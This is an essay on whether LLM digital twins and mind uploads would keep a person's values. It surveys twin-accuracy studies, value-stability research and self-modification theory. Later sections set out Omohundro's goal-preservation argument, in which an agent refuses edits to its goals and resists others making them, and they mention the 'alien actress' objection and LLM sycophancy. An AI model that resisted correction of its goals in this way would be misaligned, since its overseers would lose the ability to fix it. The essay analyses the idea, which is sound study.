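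The score also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. If the woman changes 20 answers out of 100 between two sessions, some changes will probably favour her family and others her work. A copy could get 20 answers wrong, all in favour of work, and have the same score.

### Telling one person from another

A model can be fairly accurate on average by predicting a typical answer for everyone. Researchers therefore also measure the correlation between the copies' answers and the originals' answers to the same question. The correlation is high if people who agree more strongly with a statement have copies that also agree more strongly with it.

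The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Language-model copies of these people built from it reached an average accuracy of 71.7 percent, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). That is about 88 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. The copies reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

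Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these copies a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm, and asked the copies the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each copy's answer was to the person's, so a copy that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

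| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers, including the demographic facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the copies hardly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. They helped to tell people apart, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' answers differed on average by 0.252 from their originals' answers, but by only 0.175 from those of the model with no personal information. Changing the language model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best.

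*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error because they stayed close to typical human scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

Other studies had better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann made copies of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.59. But these questions came from the same survey as the records, and one answer about a person's job or household can often be inferred from another. Peng's participants took part in entirely new studies, which is more like what an upload would face.

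Park and colleagues have since revised their paper with results from a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one comparison, copies that had both the interview and survey answers agreed with their originals 73 percent of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64 percent. The originals agreed with themselves 80 percent of the time. These copies were closer to the person than to the generic model, while Peng's team had found the opposite. Peng's team had tried several recent models without much success, so the types of question may explain part of the difference.

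Some of this agreement has little to do with values. In their interviews, people directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten more. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript at random, the accuracy of the copies that used interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so most of the detail in a person's life story made little difference to the score.

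### Choices with something at stake

Participants in Park's study also played five games for real money. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how to split a sum with another. The table shows how far various predictions in the rewritten version of the study were from people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.39 |
| Copy with the interview and survey in its context | 0.29 |
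| The average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Copy that knew only demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 0.24 |
| The person's own choice two weeks later | 0.21 |

Giving the copies two hours of interview and a long survey did not improve their predictions of how generous or trusting someone would be. The copies also favoured the choices that earn the most money more than people did. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error of any model, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone and tended to overestimate generosity. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

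The stakes in these games were small. Records of real spending would be better evidence, since what people say they prefer in questionnaires often differs from what they buy. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) therefore proposes building copies of shoppers from their past transactions. The woman's receipts might show that she buys cheap shoes for herself and expensive ones for her daughter. They would not show whether she would move abroad for her research, because she may face that choice only once in her life.

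Matching a person's behavior is even harder in new situations. People tend to keep whatever option someone has preselected for them, which psychologists call the *default effect*. Peng's copies showed a strong default effect in a famous published experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the language model's training text included descriptions of the famous experiment. Training text has no descriptions of how people behaved in some situations an upload might face, such as waking up as one of a thousand copies.

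None of these experiments let a copy run its own affairs for months or years. The nearest evidence comes from comparing what language models say about themselves with what they do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whoever is present. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the link disappeared for sycophancy.

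Giving the models a *persona*, a description of someone to imitate, made their statements about themselves more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those statements. These personas weren't copies of real people, but many record-based copies use the same technique with more detail. So asking the woman's copy what it values may be as poor a test as asking an emulation.

### What fills the gaps in the records

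Where the records don't settle a question, the underlying language model supplies the answer. Peng's copies were more trusting than their originals, more willing to pay tax for other people's healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. Their answers correlated less with their originals' on questions where some responses are more socially acceptable than others. A kinder and more agreeable copy would be a poor copy of an unkind person. If everyone's copy were built on the same model, the copies might all be agreeable in the same way.

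The agreeableness may partly come from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-training made the predictions worse in all three families of models, and in the Qwen family, whose generations they compared, it did more damage in newer models. Adding details such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire scores barely changed predictions about individuals, though a two-hour interview provides much more information. A model fine-tuned on human choices did better, even on tasks it had not seen, so different training could reduce the problem.

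A second source of error is built into prediction itself. Suppose people rate the importance of family over career at 4 out of 7 on average, and the woman's records point to 7. If half of the variation in such records reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is

4 + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 5.5.

This is sensible forecasting, but a copy that acted on it would have only half of what sets her apart from other people. In Peng's studies, the copies' answers varied less than the originals' for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The copies were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and habits of worship. People whose convictions are furthest from average may therefore be the hardest to copy from records.

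### Predicting someone and wanting what they want

A biographer who had studied the woman for years might predict most of her choices without caring about her daughter. The same could be true of a model that predicted her perfectly.

Suppose developers train a copy of a woman on her records, put it in a robot body and set it to do whatever she would do. One evening the copy notices early signs of a dangerous infection in her daughter, which the woman would have been too tired to notice. A copy that wanted the girl to be well would call a doctor, while one that wanted to act as the woman would have acted would go to bed. Until that evening, both goals might have led to the same behaviour. Because the same behaviour can fit different preferences, no set of records could have shown which goal the copy had.

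This difference might disappear if the model were good enough. To predict what a mother will do in every possible situation, a program may need some internal process that responds to her daughter's needs just as the mother's concern does. At some point, it would no longer be clear what the program lacked that the mother has. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth takes a similar view, though he has no proof: an AI that learned a person's wants well enough to serve her across very different tasks would probably end up running a full emulation of her.

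### Wyeth's proposal

Wyeth wants to reach that point through *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to predict what a person will do in the situations she encounters. He takes seriously an objection from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a network to an alien actress playing a human.

The objection rests on the fact that predicting someone can be harder than simulating her. A simulation of the woman only has to produce one thing she might plausibly say, while a predictor has to assign a probability to whatever she actually says. To estimate that probability by simulating her, it might have to run the simulation thousands of times and count the results. Training could therefore favour a system that is more intelligent than the woman and calculates what she will do without being like her. Such a system might behave quite differently from her in a new situation.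 Wyeth accepts the argument but says it is unclear whether the system would have long-term goals of its own.

His answer is to make the woman's next action easier to predict. If the available data fully determined it, one run of an accurate simulation would predict it with certainty, and the actress would have no advantage. He would therefore give the network recordings of the woman's brain, body and behaviour. But with live recordings, the network could just detect a decision she had already made. To prevent this, he would use older and older recordings as training went on, so the network had to learn how her decisions form.

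Wyeth insists on training the network from scratch, whereas Dearnaley imagines starting from a model of humans in general. A network trained from scratch would probably not end up much more intelligent than the woman, even if something went wrong, and it would have no assistant's habits to revert to. But it would need far more data about her than a digital twin does. If she spoke 15,000 words a day, recording every word for fifty years would yield about 270 million, while developers train large language models on trillions. The brain recordings would have to make up the difference, and researchers can't yet record single neurons across a human brain.

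Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is that the woman's actions depend on what happens around her, so a network that predicts them might also learn to predict the outside world and no longer be a model of her alone. To prevent that, he would have to train it in a carefully constructed environment where the data already included everything she was reacting to. He doesn't know how difficult that would be.

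One reader doubted that the network would still act like the person in situations unlike those in its training. The reader called this kind of generalisation a notorious problem in machine learning, and had heard of little progress despite many people's work on it. Wyeth replied that neural networks are rapidly getting better at generalising and that theorists are beginning to understand why. Peng's copies had weak results in new studies, which gives the reader's doubt some support. But those copies were language models with questionnaires in their context, so their results don't test Wyeth's method.

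The network would also have to learn from experience as the woman does. A new job or a bereavement would change her, but a network that had only learned to imitate her at forty might keep acting as she did then, or change in ways she never would. Wyeth is trying to develop a theory of how to train a network to keep learning as a particular person would, but he says he has not made much progress yet.

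## What would life as software do to a person's values?

Suppose the laboratory makes an accurate emulation of the woman, including the way her brain learns from experience, and nobody edits it afterwards. The upload starts with her values and then changes only as she would have if the same things had happened to her. Its values could still change a great deal, because some of what happens to an upload has never happened to anyone. It may never be hungry or grow old. It may think a thousand times faster than the woman's daughter and share its memories with dozens of copies.

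An upload in this position would soon behave differently, but often only because something it had wanted as a means to something else was no longer useful. The examples below are guesses about what might happen to the woman's upload.

| Change in situation | A want that loses its object | A terminal value that might change |
|---|---|---|
| No hunger | Keeping the fridge full | Enjoying meals with friends |
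| No ageing or fixed lifespan | Saving for old age | Preferring old friends to new ones |
| A virtual body | Sparing a bad knee | Enjoying physical effort |
| Running 1,000 times faster | Phoning her daughter every evening | Caring how her daughter is |
| Having copies | Doing every task personally | Wanting to make the discovery herself |

An examiner could test whether the value had survived by restoring the old circumstances. If the upload slowed to human speed, had dinner with the daughter and was soon as absorbed in the daughter's life as the woman used to be, the value had probably survived. But if this took weeks of dinners, the dinners might have created a new attachment instead of reviving the old one.

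### No hunger and no ageing

Hunger can dominate what a person wants without replacing their convictions. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys kept 36 conscientious objectors on about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men thought constantly about eating, studied cookbooks and lost interest in sex. Most of this faded in the months after they could eat freely. When Leah Kalm and Richard Semba interviewed 18 of them almost sixty years later, the men still spoke of the convictions that had led them to volunteer.

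An upload that never felt hungry would be in the opposite position, and the experiment suggests that it would have more attention for its other interests. Well-fed people with secure homes spend years on music, politics and their children, and a patient who can only be fed through a tube doesn't stop loving her family. These examples count against the argument that a mind without bodily needs could not want what humans want because those needs underlie everything else. The argument is stronger for wants that depend directly on the body, such as sexual desire or the wish to rest.

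The body may also contribute to emotion. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann reported that 25 men with spinal injuries felt less anger and fear than before, especially if the injury was high on the spine and cut off feeling from more of the body. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and two colleagues found that people with such injuries still had intense emotions, and some felt fear more strongly than before. The brain can apparently produce strong feelings with much less information from the body, but these patients still had hormones, a heartbeat and sensation in the face, which an upload without a simulated body would lack.

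People with *locked-in syndrome* are fully aware but can move little more than their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues asked members of a French patients' association about their quality of life, and 47 of the 65 whose answers they could analyse said they were happy. Unhappy patients may have been less likely to reply. The survey suggests that a person can lose nearly all control of their body and still find life worth living. But happiness is a poor measure of values, because some patients may have stayed happy by coming to care about different things. Researchers who study illness call this *response shift*, a change in what patients consider important, what standards they apply or what they mean by a good life.

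A virtual body can affect behaviour too. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people taller or shorter bodies in virtual reality, and those with taller bodies bargained harder over money. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show whether years in a tall body would make someone more domineering.

An upload that stayed the same could also end up with different values from the woman, since she would continue to age. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) lists three possible causes of value change in adults that Schwartz identified: upheavals in society, physical decline, and events such as marriage or retirement. Older people tend to value security, tradition and the welfare of others more, and novelty and personal success less. Part of this is a difference between generations. But if physical decline causes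 some of it, an ageless upload scanned at forty might remain more ambitious than the woman would be at seventy. Its developers could simulate ageing, but they would have to decide how much of it was part of her and how much was illness.

### No fixed end

The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued that people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left. They seek new information and contacts when the future seems long, but spend their time on the people who already matter to them when it seems short.

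In 1999 Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz tested this by asking people to choose between spending time with a close relative, the author of a book they had read or a new acquaintance. Older people favoured the relative more than younger people did. This difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine that a medical advance would give them twenty more years of healthy life.

If an imaginary phone call from a doctor can do this, the prospect of living for centuries might draw an upload away from the woman's family. That wouldn't necessarily mean it loved them less. People with little time left see their closest relatives first partly because they can't see everyone, and an upload could expect to have time for everyone later. But the daughter would still have a human lifespan, so an upload that kept postponing its visits could make a serious mistake without any change in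 its values.

An upload's mind might also deteriorate with age. Hanson suggests in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn. He compares this to old software that reaches the limits of its design. Nobody has data on the question, since no human brain has stored more than about 120 years of experience.

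### Speed and isolation

At 1,000 times human speed, the upload would wait almost three hours for the daughter to finish a ten-second answer. If they spoke once a week, the upload would live through about 19 years between calls. Writing would be easier, but the upload would still change far more between replies than the girl would.

Hanson points out that such an upload would also find computers slow and the Earth large, since messages would seem to take longer to arrive. Savings that earned 5 percent in a calendar year would earn only about 0.005 percent in each year the upload experienced. It would have less reason to save, even if it was exactly as patient as the woman, so an observer might conclude that it had become reckless.

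Hanson expects fast uploads to live among others that run at the same speed, so they wouldn't have to be alone. He imagines some with bodies 7 millimetres tall, moving about 260 times faster than ours in a miniature landscape where an artificial sun rises 260 times a day. These neighbours would be good company, but they could gradually replace the woman's family as the people the upload cared about most.

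Hanson thinks an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The evidence from people is mixed. Many psychiatrists have described severe harm from solitary confinement. But Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed male prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that those in isolation did not, on average, get worse. Other psychologists have disputed the study's methods.

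In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow, and the organisers delayed their messages to and from the outside for much of that time. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported that one man was often depressed and another slept badly for months, while two showed no distress. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. A group of fast uploads might likewise come to see the slower people outside as the problem.

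These studies measured symptoms and behaviour, so they can't show whether isolation changes what people value most. The prisoners and the crew also expected to get out, and they lived at the same speed as the people waiting for them. Even so, six carefully chosen men reacted differently from one another, which is a reason to doubt that all uploads would react alike.

### Living among copies

The woman took pride in being the person in her field who noticed what others missed. If a hundred copies of her notice the same things, no copy can take pride in being the only one who does. A copy might be glad that more research is getting done, or it might take up something the others don't do.

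Hanson expects the second reaction, and thinks that an upload in a family of a million copies would try harder to be different, even in its values. His evidence is that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grew up apart. But in 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues found that identical twins reared apart were about as alike in personality as those reared together. The wish to stand out may still be real, but it doesn't seem to make twins much less alike.

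Copies could also become more alike if they spent all their time together and confirmed one another's opinions. Either way, the change would come from the company they kept. (Which copies would become most numerous is a separate matter.)

### How stable are values in ordinary lives?

Researchers have measured how values change over decades only in biological people. Psychologists usually report a correlation between two surveys of the same people, which is high if, for example, those who cared most about tradition in the first survey still care most about it in the second.

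Leijen and colleagues measured nine of Schwartz's values seven times in 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, was 0.53. Over the full 12 years it was 0.44. Self-direction was the most stable value, at 0.48, and power was the least stable, at 0.38.

They also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, with 0.64 for baby boomers but only 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group. The values of someone scanned at 25 might therefore have changed a good deal even without being uploaded.

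The figures vary between studies. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 for openness to change over gaps of three and a half years, among Germans who were about 28 when the study began. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 and negligible changes in the averages, so values can withstand some upheaval. But people went through the pandemic with the same bodies and mostly the same families, and they expected it to end.

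There is more evidence on personality traits, such as sociability or conscientiousness, which are habits of feeling and behaviour related to values but distinct from them. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and standardised the gap between surveys at 6.7 years. The correlation between surveys rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), an analysis of 189 samples with 178,503 people, found little further increase after age 25.

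*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), the longest study with comparable measurements, compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in adolescence and fifty years later. The average correlation between the two was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 percent of the participants had clearly changed.

A correlation can miss a change that everyone shares. In Damian's study, the average person changed by half a standard deviation on each trait, generally towards greater maturity. If life as software made every upload colder by the same small amount each year, the correlation between their first and last surveys would still be perfect.

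### Do people see it coming?

A volunteer for uploading has to guess how much her new life will change her. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The researchers called this the *end of history illusion*. In a related experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play now.

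The study's main weakness is that it compared different people and relied on memory. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have improved. Quoidbach and his co-authors checked the personality results against a survey that had followed the same people for about ten years, and found that the remembered change was realistic. They had no such check for values. In 2019 Hagen Harris and Michael Busseri followed the same Americans over time to see how well they predicted their life satisfaction, and did not find the illusion.

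Asking for a single prediction can also hide change that a person expects. Suppose the woman rates tradition 4 out of 7 and expects her rating to move by one point in the next decade, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single prediction is still 4, so a researcher would record that she expected no change.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in people in general between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents thought personality traits changed less than health, income or self-esteem. The team then analysed eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that average personality changed about as much as many of the other characteristics. Extraversion, for example, fell by 0.78 standard deviations over the lifespan. The importance of religion, the item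 closest to a value, had the smallest total of year-to-year changes among the 32 measures.

Volunteers may therefore be too confident that they will stay the same, but the evidence is weaker for values than for personality. None of these forecasts involved a change as large as uploading.

### A thousand years in one

At 1,000 times human speed, an upload lives through a century in about 37 days. If values change at the usual rate per year of experience, the woman's daughter could see more change in her mother's upload in one summer than she would have seen in her mother's whole life.

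How much change that means depends on whether it keeps accumulating. Take a ten-year correlation of 0.7, which is realistic for adult personality. If the same proportion is lost in every decade, the correlation after *t* years is

r(*t*) = 0.7^(*t*/10),

and after a century it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The alternative is that part of what makes people differ never changes. The correlation then falls towards the size of that stable part, *s*, and stays there:

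r(*t*) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × c^(*t*/10),

where *c* is the share of the changeable part that survives each decade. The table uses two possible values of *s* and sets *c* so that the correlation after ten years is always 0.7.

| Time for the upload | Calendar time | Change keeps compounding | Levels off at 0.4 | Levels off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 days | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 years | 7 days | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
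| 50 years | 18 days | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 100 years | 37 days | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.03 means that if many people were uploaded, knowing which of them had cared most about tradition would barely help predict which uploads would care most about it a century later. It doesn't mean that each person would keep 3 percent of their values.

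Multiplying the correlations between consecutive surveys underestimates how stable people's answers are over the long term. In the Dutch study, the six correlations multiply to about 0.02, but the measured correlation over the whole period was 0.44. Much of the gap comes from measurement error. If people never changed but a fifth of the variation in their answers was noise, any two surveys would correlate at 0.8. Multiplying two of these correlations would give 0.64, wrongly suggesting that people had changed.

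After removing the noise, people's values appear to change more slowly, but the change could still compound. The Dutch averages fit a simple model in which about 45 percent of the variation in answers is noise and the correlation between people's real values at the start and later falls by about 2 percent a year. That correlation would be 0.83 after ten years and 0.15 after a century. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) makes a similar correction for an American study with three surveys about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, it estimates a true correlation of 0.83 over twenty years. If the correlation kept falling at the same rate, it would be 0.39 after a century.

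For personality, the evidence leans towards correlations levelling off over time. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attributed 83 percent of the reliable variation in traits to influences that stay the same. This is probably too high, because their model implies that correlations should hardly fall between ten and twenty years, whereas in the American study the correlation for neuroticism fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Damian and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts that correlations with adolescent personality would level off at about 0.20. Damian and colleagues found an uncorrected correlation of 0.23 after fifty years, but a correlation that kept shrinking to 0.7 of its value each decade would have reached 0.17, which is too close for this result alone to decide the matter. A smaller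 study found no significant correlation over 63 years, but it compared teachers' ratings of the participants as children with the participants' ratings of themselves in old age.

Researchers haven't tracked people's values for long enough to tell. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* mentions only two earlier studies that took a lifespan approach to adult values, and the longest series in either covers 26 years.

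Neither pattern can be extended to a thousand years. Compounding requires a constant rate of change, and Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) warns that the rate may not be constant even over a decade. Levelling off requires the stabilising influences to continue. Damian and her co-authors suggest that these include genes and people's tendency to seek out the same kinds of roles and surroundings. An emulation would keep the brain that the woman's genes helped to build, but it might lose her job, her neighbours and her marriage within a subjective week.

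The number of years may also be the wrong measure. If values change mainly in response to events, an upload that spent a century alone with a mathematical problem might change less than a woman who had a child and changed careers within two years. But the century alone might have the larger effect if values change through reflection or boredom.

### If the upload approves of the change

Suppose that after a subjective century the upload has lost interest in medicine and hardly thinks about the woman's daughter. It composes music all day, says it has never been happier and doesn't want to go back. This is value drift by definition, but people disagree about whether anything has been lost.

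One view is that a change in values isn't a loss if the person later approves of it. Most adults are glad that they no longer want what they wanted at six, and a man who has given up his racism hasn't wronged his younger self. If a change counted as a loss whenever the earlier person would have objected, much of growing up would be a loss. *Personality Change, Well-Being and Authenticity*, an analysis of 16 samples with 24,000 people, found that changes in personality traits were associated with feeling more authentic.

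But the person who approves of the change already has the new values. If one copy of the woman became a composer and another a ruthless financier, each might be pleased with its own life and horrified by the other's. Their approval would not show whether either change was an improvement, since a successfully brainwashed person approves too.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he does ask her to revoke it. Many readers feel that she still owes something to the young man, which would not be so if only his later approval mattered. Their sympathy may depend on his cause. If he had promised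 the land to a violent sect and changed his mind at fifty, the same readers might want her to break her promise.

Another approach is to judge the change by how it came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting something because they can't have it, like the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. An upload that stopped caring about the daughter because every conversation took days would resemble the fox, but one that took up music because it discovered how much it loved it would not. This seems to me the most useful distinction of the three, though it is often hard to apply.

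Over a century, the woman's own standards for a good reason to change her values might shift too, and some of the changes people value most, such as coming to love a child, don't begin with a reason.

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why a volunteer can't settle in advance whether her upload's life would be good. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person wants and can't be fully imagined beforehand. The volunteer could judge the upload's future by her present values, which the upload may not keep, or by the upload's future values, which she doesn't yet know.

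A laboratory that uploaded a woman could save a copy of the upload on the first day, start it a century later and show it what the running upload had become. If the saved copy was appalled, that would be direct evidence that the woman would have objected. A defender of the change could answer that the saved copy lacked the experience to judge, like a child asked about romance. Giving it that experience would take another century, which might change its values too.

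Asking an upload more often whether it approves of changes in its values wouldn't necessarily prevent a large change. Suppose the weight it gives to family over work starts at 0.52 and falls by 0.005 a year. Each year's change would be too small to notice among ordinary mood swings, and the upload might approve of every one. After a hundred years the weight would be 0.02, and the upload would choose work in almost every conflict between the two.

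## What would uploads change in themselves, and could they keep their values fixed?

An upload with access to its own program could also change its values on purpose. In an afternoon, it could reduce a fear, double its patience or delete its love for its daughter. It could also try to prevent anyone, including itself, from ever making such changes. Most of the theory about this choice comes from AI research, which suggests that a consistent agent would keep its values unchanged.

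### The case for leaving values alone

*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals, because changing them would make those goals less likely to be met. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would have this tendency. Applied to the woman's upload, the argument has five steps:

1. The upload wants the daughter to flourish, and does whatever it expects to help her most.
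2. What it wants later will determine what it does later.
3. If it stopped caring about the daughter, it would stop helping her, and she would probably be worse off.
4. It can foresee this, and it judges the edit by what it wants now.
5. It therefore refuses the edit, and has a reason to stop anyone else from making it.

The argument holds even if the goal isn't noble. Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He allows for rare exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and the losing side in a war might accept changes that preserved some of its goals to avoid destruction. An upload that couldn't pay for its computing time might likewise agree to love a sponsor's products, since it could do nothing for the daughter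 if it stopped running.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one type of agent. In their model, an agent chooses at every step an action and the utility function it will use next. Its choice depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and on whether it realises that changing its utility function will change its behaviour.

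Suppose the upload gives each year a score between 0 and 1 for how well the daughter's life goes, and counts each year 0.9 times as much as the year before. With the upload's help, every year scores 0.7, so the future is worth

0.7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.

The upload could edit itself to be perfectly content whatever happened to the person it was helping. It would then stop helping her, and each of her years would score only 0.5 by its old standard but 1 by its new one. The table uses Everitt's names for the three types of agent.

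| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later self to follow | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The values it will have then | Its planned behaviour | 7 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | Its present values | Its present behaviour | 7 | 7 | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | Its present values | Its edited behaviour | 7 | 5 | Refuses |

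Everitt and colleagues proved each of these results in general. Permanent contentment is the best choice for a hedonistic agent, because no future can score more than 1 at any step. An ignorant agent may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing perfectly will never adopt behaviour that does worse by its original utility function, though it may make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations. Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a realistic agent will not change its utility function if it edits itself only for a definite gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that choose at random between equally good options.

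These are formal results, so their relevance depends on their assumptions. The realistic agent plans perfectly, foresees the effects of every edit and has a single utility function. That function must depend only on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on the edits themselves.

### Which kind of agent is a person?

People resemble all three kinds of agent. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them happy to abandon their children, as a realistic agent would. But someone who moves abroad because "I'll get used to it" is partly judging the move by tastes she doesn't have yet, like a hedonistic agent. And a teenager who tries a cigarette without imagining the craving resembles an ignorant agent. Adoption and emigration, the examples in *Choosing for changing selves I*, raise the problem Paul described, which is whether to choose by one's present or future values.

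An upload would begin with the same mixture. It might also lack a consistent utility function to protect, and it would probably care about its own character. If the woman wants to be patient for its own sake, and not just because patience is good for her daughter, her present values favour an edit to her own mind. The theorem excludes such wishes, so it can't show that someone who has them would refuse to edit herself.

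Two studies give some evidence about which edits people would accept. In 2014 Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts found that most of the people they surveyed wanted to change their personalities, for example by becoming more conscientious or less anxious. But in 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that young people were much less willing to take a drug that altered a trait they considered fundamental to themselves than one that improved a trait such as memory. The difference disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling them to be who they already were. These participants were imagining a pill, so the results are only weak evidence about uploads. They suggest that a volunteer would be reluctant to edit her core values, but that good marketing might overcome her reluctance.

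### Reasons to edit

Ending pain would be the easiest edit to justify. Biological people need pain to avoid injury, and those born without it often hurt themselves badly, but an upload in a simulated body may have nothing to injure. The edit could still have side effects. In 2016, Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way gave volunteers either paracetamol or a placebo, and those who took the drug rated other people's pain as less severe. The experiment only measured reactions to short descriptions over about an hour. But if the brain uses some of the same circuits to feel pain and to respond to someone else's, an upload that switched off its own pain might be less moved by other people's.

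Other edits would strengthen one want by weakening competing ones. Dearnaley notes that people already pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic, a drug that reduces hunger, because they want to be healthier or more attractive. An upload could similarly reduce its boredom or its urge to check messages. A critic of Dearnaley's replied that Ozempic users are only pursuing their deeper goals more effectively. That is often true, and such edits are compatible with goal preservation. But the upload would have to know which of its wants is the obstacle. An upload that removed its restlessness to finish a paper might discover that the restlessness had also made it curious.

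The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work explains why someone might want to change a desire for its own sake. In 1971 he distinguished *first-order desires*, such as wanting a drink, from *second-order desires*, which are about what to desire. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt thought that caring about which desires move one to act is essential to being a person. Biological people can address this concern only through effort, therapy or drugs that have many other effects, while an upload could perhaps delete the craving.

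An upload with an unwanted craving could end the conflict by deleting either the craving or its objection to the craving, and it would be glad afterwards in both cases. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would choose to remove the craving when thinking clearly, but the same controls would be available when the craving was strongest, and the addict might then remove the objection instead. The woman's upload might have a similar conflict between exhaustion and devotion to the daughter, and removing either would bring relief equally quickly.

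*Wireheading* means stimulating a mind's reward system directly instead of doing the things that normally cause reward. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and wore a sore into the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

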